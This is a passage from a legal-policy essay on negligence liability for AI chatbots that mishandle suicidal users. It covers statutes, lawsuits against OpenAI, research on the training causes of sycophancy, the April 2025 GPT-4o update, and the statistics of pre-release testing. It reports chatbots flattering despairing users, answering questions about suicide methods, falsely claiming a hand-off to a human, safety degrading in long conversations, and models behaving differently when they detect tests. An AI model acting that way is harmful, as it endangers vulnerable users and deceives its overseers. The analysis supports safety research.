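An operator must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must publish its details. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

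If Nora's company had no protocol, her claim would be fairly strong. She belongs to the group the statute protects and suffered the kind of injury it is meant to prevent, although she would still have to prove causation. But her chatbot gave her a crisis number twice, so the company would argue that it had a protocol and that the statute doesn't require a perfect one. Nora could answer that a protocol that let the chatbot discuss suicide with her wasn't really designed to prevent harm.

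In any case, SB 243 does not cover her main complaint, because it has no rule against agreeing with a despairing adult for six weeks. An operator could report thousands of referrals without knowing whether its chatbot had made those users' despair worse. The bill was once more demanding. According to a California Legislature analysis, an amendment replaced independent audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its supporters because of the amendments.

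### Rules about catastrophes

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually known as SB 315, shows how little the other state laws have to do with Nora's situation. Under the Act, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done something specific, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A chatbot flaw that contributed to a hundred suicides in a hundred separate conversations probably wouldn't qualify.

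Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Illinois borrowed many core obligations from the California and New York laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states have in effect set a national compliance standard. That may be true for catastrophic risk, but a developer could meet the standard without testing how its model responds to a suicidal user.

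Nora therefore couldn't use these laws to establish negligence per se, for the same reason that the owner of the sheep lost, but they could still produce useful evidence. Illinois will require developers to publish each new model's intended uses, and a company that listed emotional support among them could hardly call her conversations unforeseeable. Her lawyers might also compare the company's safety work on biological weapons with its work on mental health. The company could reply that a much larger possible disaster deserved more attention. That would be fair unless it had done almost nothing about the smaller, more frequent harm.

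The European Union's 2025 code of practice comes a little closer to addressing harm to individual users. Its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models and concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Nora's chatbot wouldn't fit easily in the last category, which mostly concerns manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. However, the chapter's rules on reporting serious incidents cover even a single death or serious harm to one person's mental health. An American court wouldn't have to follow the code, but a plaintiff could cite it to show that developers can track such cases.

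The risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, is broad enough to cover Nora's case but too vague to help her much. Choi notes that the framework lists principles such as safety, privacy and fairness but leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment". Two companies could follow it and set very different limits on how often a model may mishandle a conversation about suicide. It would mainly help Nora if the company had claimed to follow it but had never measured that risk.

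### Why compliance is usually a minimum

A company that obeys every relevant statute can still be negligent, just as a driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog may be driving carelessly. Legislators write rules for typical situations, often after bargaining with the companies they regulate, and they can't know what a developer will later learn about its model. If a company's tests showed that its chatbot encouraged despair in long conversations, displaying legally required crisis messages wouldn't excuse it for leaving the problem alone.

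The California and Illinois legislatures seem to have wanted this result. California's SB 243 preserves an operator's duties under other laws. In the preamble to *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. An earlier, engrossed version of Illinois's SB 315 gave injured people no new right to sue but left their existing rights intact.

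Compliance with a rule is still evidence of care, and its weight depends on how closely the rule matches the precaution in dispute. Suppose a parent argues that a chatbot should have reminded a child to take a break every hour. California's legislators considered break reminders and chose an interval of three hours, so jurors would have good reason to accept that interval. Compliance with the same rule would not be evidence that the developer took care to limit sycophancy. A legislature can also make compliance a complete defence, as some safe-harbour proposals are meant to do.

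### A company's own policies

Suppose Nora's company had published a policy that trained staff would review every suicide-risk flag within a day. A classifier flagged her messages in the third week, and nobody had read the flag by the time she tried to kill herself three weeks later. Her lawyers would want the jury to see that policy. Och warns that plaintiffs can present a company's ambitious statements as a duty it imposed on itself and failed to meet.

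Courts generally let jurors consider a company's own policies but don't treat them as the legal standard. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer had slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told jurors that the store's rules tended to show what the store recognised as ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It reasoned that a company may set itself rules stricter than the law requires, and that the law should encourage this.

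Nora's case shows why this compromise is sensible. The one-day policy is good evidence that the company knew flags could be urgent and thought it could review them quickly. It doesn't prove that a review on the second day would have been careless. But three weeks is far longer than any sensible interval, so arguing that the policy was ambitious would do little to help the company.

A public promise can matter more if someone relies on it. If a father lets his daughter use a chatbot because the company advertises that it will alert parents when a child is in danger, he may watch her less closely himself. If the company then provides the alerts carelessly, she may be less safe than if it had offered nothing. Courts can base a duty of care on that kind of reliance.

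### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without good grounds that ChatGPT was safe, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states allege that ChatGPT assisted with violence and suicide, encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They describe a façade of safety that included an age rating of 12 or 13 and over and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose civil penalties.

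OpenAI answered that no system can be perfect. It pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and asked for industry-wide rules. Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying it’s hurting kids* (2026) notes that all the alleged incidents may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states replied that it's far from clear the current version is safer, and Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

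These suits rely on consumer-protection statutes, so the central issue is whether OpenAI misled people, which is separate from whether it took reasonable care. A company that accurately warned users that it did no safety testing might not deceive anyone but could easily be negligent, and a company that took reasonable care could still deceive people by advertising more than it did. Florida's June 2026 suit raises both issues because it combines claims of deception, negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

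Specific statements should matter more than vague ones in either kind of case. The states object to claims that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable", but a jury can't derive much of a safety standard from those words. Jurors can check a statement about how the company tests a model or reviews flags against the company's records.

California's attorney general made that sort of comparison in November, in a suit over an attack by OpenAI's experimental agents on another company. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it had robust safeguards. In October, OpenAI had said in response to the other states that it was reviewing its misaligned models and had found nothing close to that attack. Nora's lawyers could make the same argument about a policy on suicide risk,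 although the California suit isn't about injured chatbot users.

### Whether this discourages companies from publishing policies

If plaintiffs can use a company's policies against it, the company has a reason to publish fewer of them. Publishing nothing would still be a poor strategy, because SB 243 and the state laws on catastrophic risk require some publication, and a plaintiff can usually obtain internal policies in discovery anyway. A company without a policy would also have trouble showing that it had thought about the danger. Och advises companies to keep their policies but to make them realistic and carry them out.

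Companies are more likely to respond by making their promises vague. A lawyer might change "staff review every flag within a day" to "we take user safety seriously", which would be easier to defend but useless to the staff and to anyone checking on them. Courts can limit this by following the Indiana approach and treating a missed target as evidence of carelessness, not automatic proof.

The Illinois law may push companies the other way. It protects statements about catastrophic risk that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. But under the engrossed bill, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and there is no similar exception for these failures. Auditors will check whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, including the duty to follow its framework, and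 a developer that promises little in that framework will find it easier to pass.

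## Reasonable care in training

Nora could not rely on a statute or an industry custom on sycophancy, so she would need experts to explain which training decisions made her chatbot so agreeable and what a careful company would have done instead. Those experts could draw on OpenAI's fairly detailed account of how one ChatGPT update went wrong, and on later research that tested the usual explanations and several remedies.

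### How training produces agreement

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at every stage of training in three small open models. Once a model had finished imitating example answers, its sycophancy score was at least 92% of what it would be after training on preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most accounts of sycophancy attribute it to the ratings people give a model's answers and overlook the developer's earlier choices of pre-training text and example answers.

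If commercial models are similar, a developer can't put all the blame on its users' taste for flattery, because it picked the example answers. But commercial models may differ, because these models are much smaller and many of their examples came from other AI models, which had already been through preference training.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating two behaviours as one. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models. Every model with only pre-training already shifted towards an answer that someone suggested in the question. But those models mostly kept their own answer when the user objected without giving reasons, while every post-trained version gave way more often. Yang and colleagues saw early versions give way too, but their simulated users also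 offered reasons and citations. Nora's chatbot might have accepted from the start that she was a burden, or it might have disagreed and then given in when she insisted. A developer that tested for only one of these behaviours could miss the other.

The developer also writes down how the model should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, discourages sycophancy, but a rule like that changes the model only if the training examples, ratings and rewards reflect it.

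People who rate answers prefer agreement, though not by much. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human ratings. Raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often the user was right. The collections differed most when the user made a mistaken claim about morality or relationships. On those claims, people voting for the answer they liked on a public website favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited across five countries to represent diverse values disfavoured it by 2.3 points. The developer decides whom to ask and what to ask them, so it has some control over how far its ratings favour agreement.

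Many developers now have another model rate answers using a rubric (a set of scoring instructions). Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write rubrics for virtues such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric favoured avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model on each of 20 rubrics picked as likely to cause trouble. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of its answers on average, against 36.9% with rubrics that favoured the opposite qualities. The effect is small, and 20 randomly chosen values gave mixed results, but anyone who read the supportiveness rubric could have seen the problem before training began.

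Training then pushes the model towards answers that earn a higher reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model agree with false beliefs more often. In the simplest case, all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers earn another, and their result becomes:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × gap)

The gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting, and β is how strongly training pushes the model towards high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, so the odds are 1 to 4. If the last term equals 3, the odds triple to 3 to 4, and the model agrees 43% of the time. Doubling β squares that term to 9, and the model agrees 69% of the time. A mild preference in the ratings can become a strong tendency in the model. If corrections get higher rewards than agreement,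 the same training makes the model less sycophantic.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user had pressed for a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, as with a thumbs-up button, because that person may believe the wrong answer.

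### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the fullest account. The update combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it individually. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

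The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI's tests before release had mostly looked good. The model did well on the company's standard sets of prompts. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

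OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and had researchers working on mirroring and emotional reliance, but none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. Testers were uneasy about the model, but its test results were good. OpenAI released it because users had liked it, a decision the company now calls "the wrong call".

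By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first users to receive the update had it for roughly five days. In a shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users and that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

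OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems with behaviour, such as deception or personality, as reasons to block a release, even on qualitative evidence and even when A/B tests look good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its other tests.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.
- It would give long-term satisfaction more weight in how it uses feedback.
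- It would announce small updates too, with their known limitations.

### Where a careful developer would have acted differently

Using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data was probably not careless in itself. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a company that ignored such complaints would look careless.

OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test is much harder to defend. Sharma and colleagues had shown 18 months earlier that people's ratings can favour agreement, and had built a test for it. OpenAI was adding a reward based on users' approval, so it had a specific reason to look for this side effect. Running such a test also costs very little compared with training a model. OpenAI could answer that the existing test was largely about facts and might not have caught a model that encouraged someone's anger. That may be true, but the company had researchers working on closely related problems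 and could have built a better test.

Whether OpenAI should have released the model is harder to judge. Not many companies would have held it back because testers vaguely felt it was off when the other results were good, and OpenAI's regret comes with hindsight. But the A/B test measured whether people liked the model, and people tend to like flattery, so a good result could hardly settle doubts about its personality. A careful developer would have asked the testers what bothered them and looked at some conversations before releasing the model.

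The quick withdrawal counts in OpenAI's favour. It also suggests that a slower release might have revealed the problem while fewer people were using the new version.

Plaintiffs can easily overstate what this episode shows. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the parents of Adam Raine, the sixteen-year-old whose death led to one of the San Francisco suits, quote OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o's responses were "overly supportive but disingenuous" as an admission about the product their son used. But OpenAI was describing the April update, and Adam died on 11 April, two weeks before its release. OpenAI's remark that it had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while is more useful to the parents, because it suggests the company knew of a problem in earlier versions.

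### Remedies for sycophancy

One remedy is to reduce the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing such agreement. They haven't measured how well the penalty preserves a model's other qualities, and it depends on a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build when a user only implies a belief. The penalty also wouldn't remove sycophancy the model already had from earlier stages of training. If most sycophancy comes from those stages, as Yang and colleagues found, most of it would remain.

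Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, instead split the reward into five parts, including separate ones for resisting pressure, using the evidence provided and getting the facts right. Sycophancy fell in all five models they trained. On a public test of whether a model adopts an answer the user hints at, it fell by up to 17 points, although they hadn't trained on hints of that kind. That improvement is substantial, but it is the best result, not the typical one. The test also measures resistance to wrong answers on factual questions, which is a different skill from disagreeing kindly with someone who says her family would be better off without her.

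### Safer answers to people in distress

Refusals can hurt people in distress, so researchers have tested other ways to respond. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models social media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and a separate model graded each reply against 29 possible faults. On posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, the share of replies with at least one fault ranged from 17.8% to 63.9% across the models. The most common fault was inattention to what the person had disclosed.

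Telling the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts led them to engage more but didn't reliably make their replies safer. Suppressing refusals inside two of the models had the same effect. A protocol developed with clinicians, with different instructions for a crisis and for less urgent distress, did consistently reduce both faults and refusals. Goel and colleagues supplied it in the prompt, so a developer could use it without retraining. However, they tested single replies to single posts, and Nora's conversations went on for six weeks.

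*PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with training as ways to make an open model decline dangerous requests supportively, by acknowledging the person, suggesting a practical step and offering a referral. On 500 prompts about subjects such as suicide, drugs and violence, a detailed prompt raised the average quality score from 72 to 92 out of 100 without harming performance on ordinary tasks. Training on about 7,000 examples made the model refuse and refer people almost every time, but its answers were less relevant to what they had written, probably because all the examples came from 14 handwritten responses. A regulator who counted crisis referrals would probably prefer the trained model, even though users might find it useless.

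Training on whole conversations looks more promising. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) trained models in simulated psychiatric interviews and tested them on 256 deliberately difficult cases. Training more than halved the rate at which they underestimated acute safety risks, and the gains carried over to interviews with psychiatrists playing patients. But the task is easier when a model is set up to conduct a clinical interview than when a user asks for help with spreadsheets and expresses despair later the same evening.

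### Memory

The lawsuits also challenge features that many people like. The Raine complaint alleges that GPT-4o's memory, which was on by default, collected details of Adam Raine's personality and beliefs and used them to keep him engaged. OpenAI denies that it is responsible for his death.

Part of this allegation has experimental support. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. A profile of someone other than the user made little difference. This was a stress test, and the effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. OpenAI said in its account of the April update that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

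The simplest alternative, leaving memory off unless the user turns it on, was clearly feasible because ChatGPT already had the setting. This would be somewhat less convenient for other users and could also make the chatbot less safe, since memory lets a system connect a factual question with despair the user expressed a week earlier. The family's own lawyers, at Edelson PC, make this point when they argue that a reasonable system would have recognised the accumulated evidence of Adam's intent.

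A better alternative would use memory to notice danger while limiting its effect on how often the model agrees with the user. The experiment suggests this is now possible, because the increase in agreement ranged from 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini to only 0.3 in Claude 4.6 Opus. It is less clear whether OpenAI could have done this in 2024.

### Human-like warmth

GPT-4o used phrases such as "I understand" and "I'm here for you", which the Raines say encouraged emotional dependence. The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died in 2025, make a similar claim. Their complaint, summarised in McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), also alleges that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing the conversation to a human and then carried on.

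If that allegation is true, it is the easiest one to judge. No user benefits from a false message about human help, and removing it has no downside.

How warm a chatbot should be in general is a much harder question. A 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues, cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, showed that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic. The Raine complaint proposes a plainer reply to suicidal users, taken from an open letter by clinicians, in which the chatbot would say that it isn't human and can't give the support they need, and would refer them to people who can. Any developer could have written such a message, though the letter appeared in September 2025, after both deaths. Other users would lose almost nothing if the chatbot used it only after a user mentioned suicide, but they would lose more if the chatbot were colder with everyone. In October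 2025 Altman wrote that ChatGPT's mental health restrictions had made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems".

### Invitations to keep talking

According to the Raine complaint, ChatGPT answered Adam Raine's questions about suicide methods and added that it was there if he wanted to talk more. His parents say this reflected a design that put session length before safety. The natural alternative is to stop rewarding long sessions, if the company rewarded them, and to train the model to end such replies by encouraging the user to contact someone. A developer could have made this change to its example answers in 2024, and most users would hardly have noticed.

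The invitation is weak evidence of bad design. Suicide-prevention guidance recommends staying engaged with a person in distress, so the same sentence could be good practice after a refusal but terrible after a dangerous answer. What OpenAI rewarded in training matters more. The company has said that it looks at usage patterns in A/B tests, which isn't the same as training a model to increase usage, and Altman has said of a later version that OpenAI isn't "usage-maxxing". The training records would show whether OpenAI trained the model to increase usage.

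### Continuing or ending the conversation

The Raines mainly argue that ChatGPT should have stopped the conversation. They allege that OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss suicide, and that the company abandoned this rule in May 2024. The new Model Spec told the model to encourage people to seek support and to offer crisis resources, but also said that it "should not change or quit the conversation". The Raines say a reasonable company would have kept the old rule or built in automatic shutdowns.

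The old rule seems narrower than the parents claim. As they quote it, the rule required the model to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. It didn't clearly cover a user who only says that he wants to die. The parents also point out that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text and forbidden images. But in one of their examples, it declines to make an image and then offers to help with something else. This shows that OpenAI could make ChatGPT refuse a request, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had a system for ending conversations.

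Some kind of shutdown was probably feasible. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. A shutdown would not have been foolproof, since the complaint also alleges that the system gave the photograph he sent on his last night a score of 0%.

The May 2024 instruction not to quit the conversation is defensible because ending conversations would mostly harm other people in distress. Answering questions about suicide methods is not defensible, and other users would have lost little if the model had refused to answer once a user disclosed suicidal thoughts. A model can refuse the dangerous request while continuing to talk and urging the person to seek human help. OpenAI's rules already prohibited the model from enabling self-harm, so the Raines' stronger argument is that the company failed to make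 the model follow them.

### Obligations a court could apply

A court doesn't have to choose a training method. It could ask whether the developer checked for side effects that it knew about, and leave the choice of remedy to the engineers. Three obligations of this kind have firm support:

- A developer shouldn't reward user approval without testing whether the model has become more sycophantic. The mechanism is well understood, and OpenAI's experience shows that it can affect a product used by hundreds of millions of people.
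- It should repeat that test on the finished version of every update, however minor, because changes that look harmless one at a time can do damage together.
- It should train the model to withhold help with suicide methods from someone who has disclosed suicidal thoughts, and check that it does so. This takes very little from other users.

Two more steps have reasonable but thinner support. Developers should check their rating instructions for hidden rewards for agreement, although the measured effect is small. They should also involve clinicians in deciding how a model answers people in distress, although the evidence for involving clinicians comes mostly from short exchanges that other models graded.

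Experts could reasonably disagree about the remaining proposals, including whether memory should be off by default, how warm a chatbot should be, and which training remedy for sycophancy works best. The case for a duty to end every conversation about suicide is the weakest.

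## Reasonable care in testing before release

A model trained to withhold suicide methods may still give them out, so its developer has to test the finished model. Product liability law has required manufacturers to test their products for decades. Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation for more than thirty years, developed two asbestos diseases, and sued the manufacturers. The evidence suggested that none of them had ever tested how their products affected insulation workers. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must know what an expert in its field would know and test its products in proportion to the danger. The third Restatement likewise treats a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, even if the seller did no testing.

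However, courts don't usually award damages for a failure to test alone. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), a case about breast implants, a California appeal court rejected a separate duty to do long-term tests when nobody knew what they would have shown. Nora would therefore have to name a test and show what it would have revealed. This is easier with a chatbot than with an implant, because her experts can run the missing test years later if the company has kept the old model.

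Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating poorly understood risks. The duty to test counters this for known dangers, but much less for a danger that only one developer suspects, because no court would expect other developers to test for it.

### From a list of harms to a release decision

The developer has to start with a list of harms, each specific enough to test. "Bad for mental health" is too vague. For *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues wrote 16 prompts for a user who believes he lives in a computer simulation. Most of the prompts test for a particular mistake, such as supporting his plan to stop his psychiatric medication, hide his beliefs from clinicians or cut off his family. For Nora's chatbot, the list would include agreeing that she is a burden, and answering a factual question whose purpose was clear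 from her earlier messages.

The developer then needs test conversations. It can adapt real ones, write its own, or have another model play the user. Some should be harmless, because otherwise a chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect score. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes self-harm tests in three groups: clearly concerning requests, benign ones such as questions about suicide-prevention research, and ambiguous ones such as fiction.

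Clinicians should help decide what counts as a failure, partly because they notice dangers that engineers miss. One of Nicholls and colleagues' prompts never mentions suicide, but the user describes his body as a chrysalis that has to dissolve. GPT-4o called this "the threshold of a new beginning". A tester looking only for the word "suicide" might well have passed that answer. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on its October 2025 update to GPT-5.

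Even trained raters need precise definitions of what to look for in a chatbot's responses. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, asked four psychology students to mark when a chatbot first told a user to end the conversation and get professional help. The students agreed only a little more often than they would have by chance. The researchers then separated advice to see a professional from advice to stop or limit chatbot use, and two coders agreed on when chatbots gave the second kind of advice in 95% of cases.

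Most developers have another model grade the answers, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of them. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used a grader that had matched human judgements 77.9% of the time. Grading errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are dangerous, and the grader catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the good answers. It will flag 80 dangerous answers and 495 good ones, so the apparent failure rate will be almost six times the true one, and it will miss 20 dangerous answers. People therefore have to read the flagged answers and a sample of the rest. A developer can also check the grader beforehand. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) did something similar by giving three chatbots a standard inventory that measures how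 well someone can tell good replies to a suicidal person from bad ones.

The company should decide what failure rate it will accept before it sees the results, because a manager with a launch date to meet can easily justify whatever rate the tests show. It should also set stricter limits for more serious failures. A clumsy referral to a crisis line is regrettable, but the model should almost never give a suicide method to someone who has disclosed a plan.

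If the model fails a test, the developer can retrain it, add a filter, release it to fewer people or hold it back. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (a published report on the models' tests), Anthropic disclosed that some responses about suicide and self-harm had become worse. It largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat site. That is a quick and sensible remedy for the site's users, but it doesn't automatically protect people using a wellness app that reaches the model through the API. To protect them, the developer would have to correct the model itself or pass the new instructions on to deployers.

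### Finding failures and counting them

Red-teamers pursue whatever seems likely to make the model fail. If one gets a suicide method out of the model after forty messages, the company knows that the failure exists and roughly how to reproduce it. It doesn't know whether this would happen to one user in a hundred or one in ten million, because ordinary users don't behave like testers. The company needs a harm evaluation to estimate that, using a fixed set of conversations scored the same way each time. The two methods work best together, because once a red-teamer has found a failure, the company can write several hundred variations on the conversation and count how often the model fails.

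Testing with simulated conversations is cheap. Hua (2025), in *AI Induced Psychosis*, used one model to play nine invented users who became increasingly psychotic while talking to eleven chatbots. The run cost about $100, or roughly $1 per conversation. Each simulated user sent only 12 messages per conversation, and longer conversations cost more, but thousands of such tests would hardly burden a large developer.

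Even thousands of tests without a failure leave room for a good deal of harm. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean result would have been less than 5% likely.

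| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million relevant conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

By OpenAI's 2025 figures, more than a million ChatGPT users a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning. If a company of that size ran 3,000 test conversations of this kind without a failure, it still couldn't rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, which would mean about a thousand failures a week. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero.

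It also matters whether the company counts failures per answer or per user. Over six weeks, Nora might easily have received 1,000 answers. If 0.1% of answers were dangerous and the failures were independent, she would have had a 63% chance of receiving at least one dangerous answer.

### Why real use can be worse than the test

The 3/n bound assumes that test conversations are a random sample of real ones, and they almost never are. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the API, which most researchers use, and half through the chat interface. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, while the chat version referred users to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the chat version behaved worse, though the gap was smaller. A developer therefore can't assume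 that an API test will overstate harm, and should test the product people use, with the same system prompt, filters and memory.

Failures also cluster. Suppose a company asks its model 30 questions 100 times each and sees no failures. If the model tends to answer a given question the same way every time, those 3,000 trials provide little more information than 30 would, and the upper bound on the failure rate is closer to 10% than to 0.1%. Clustering can also concentrate harm, so that a few users in long, unusual conversations see dozens of dangerous answers while most users never see one.

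A model may also behave differently when something in a conversation suggests that it is being tested. Moore and colleagues worried about this because their software had replaced real names with invented full names, sometimes with professional titles, which look odd in a casual chat. In a September 2026 revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should consider its findings on evaluation awareness. Those tests weren't about suicide, but a mental health test could have the same weakness.

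Tests built from deliberately hard cases, like those OpenAI ran on GPT-5, can make a model look worse than it is. Pointing this out doesn't help a company that hasn't estimated how often its model fails in ordinary use.

### Single questions about suicide

In 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, published one of the more careful tests of how chatbots answer questions about suicide. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Well Responding to Low and High Risk Suicide Questions* (2025) explains that clinicians graded 30 hypothetical questions at five levels of risk. The researchers put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, and recorded whether each of the 9,000 responses answered the question directly.

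The chatbots handled the lowest-risk and highest-risk questions well but had problems with those in between. ChatGPT and Claude always gave direct answers to the very-low-risk questions, and none of the three chatbots answered the very-high-risk ones, according to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reports that ChatGPT directly answered 78% of the high-risk questions, one level below very high risk. ChatGPT and Claude both answered a question about which type of poison has the highest rate of completed suicide. Yet the chatbots often hesitated to answer questions from people looking for therapeutic help.

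The same review describes an experiment in which three models rated veterans' suicide risk. The models underrated the most acute cases and overrated the least acute, and GPT-4o recommended hospitalization for everyone. A developer that tested only obvious emergencies would have missed most of these errors.

The RAND study used directness, a crude measure of safety, and gave the chatbots each question without any conversation history. Nora's factual question might have counted as low risk on its own, and only a test that includes her earlier messages can show whether a chatbot takes them into account.

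Developers report better results, mostly on clearer cases. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that its three newest models responded appropriately to 98.6–99.3% of single requests that involved clear risk, and refused fewer than one in a thousand benign ones. If the risky test requests resembled real ones, even the best of those scores would mean 7,000 poor responses per million such requests. OpenAI's October 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 93.3% on conversations about self-harm intent, up from 87.4% in August, and 97.6% on emotional reliance, up from 50.7%. OpenAI explains that its scores measure whether an answer broke its rules. A useless answer could therefore still pass.

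The latest system cards don't support the assumption that each new model is safer than the last. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports better handling of difficult requests taken from real use, including some where the danger comes from context. But in Anthropic's September 2026 tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's recent models had.

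### What happens in long conversations

A language model bases each answer on the conversation so far as well as on its training. If earlier messages treat a delusion as real, the next answer is more likely to do so too. OpenAI acknowledged a version of this problem in an August 2025 blog post, which the Raine family's complaint quotes. It wrote that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Its example was a chatbot that first recommends a suicide hotline but, after many messages, gives an answer that goes against its safeguards.

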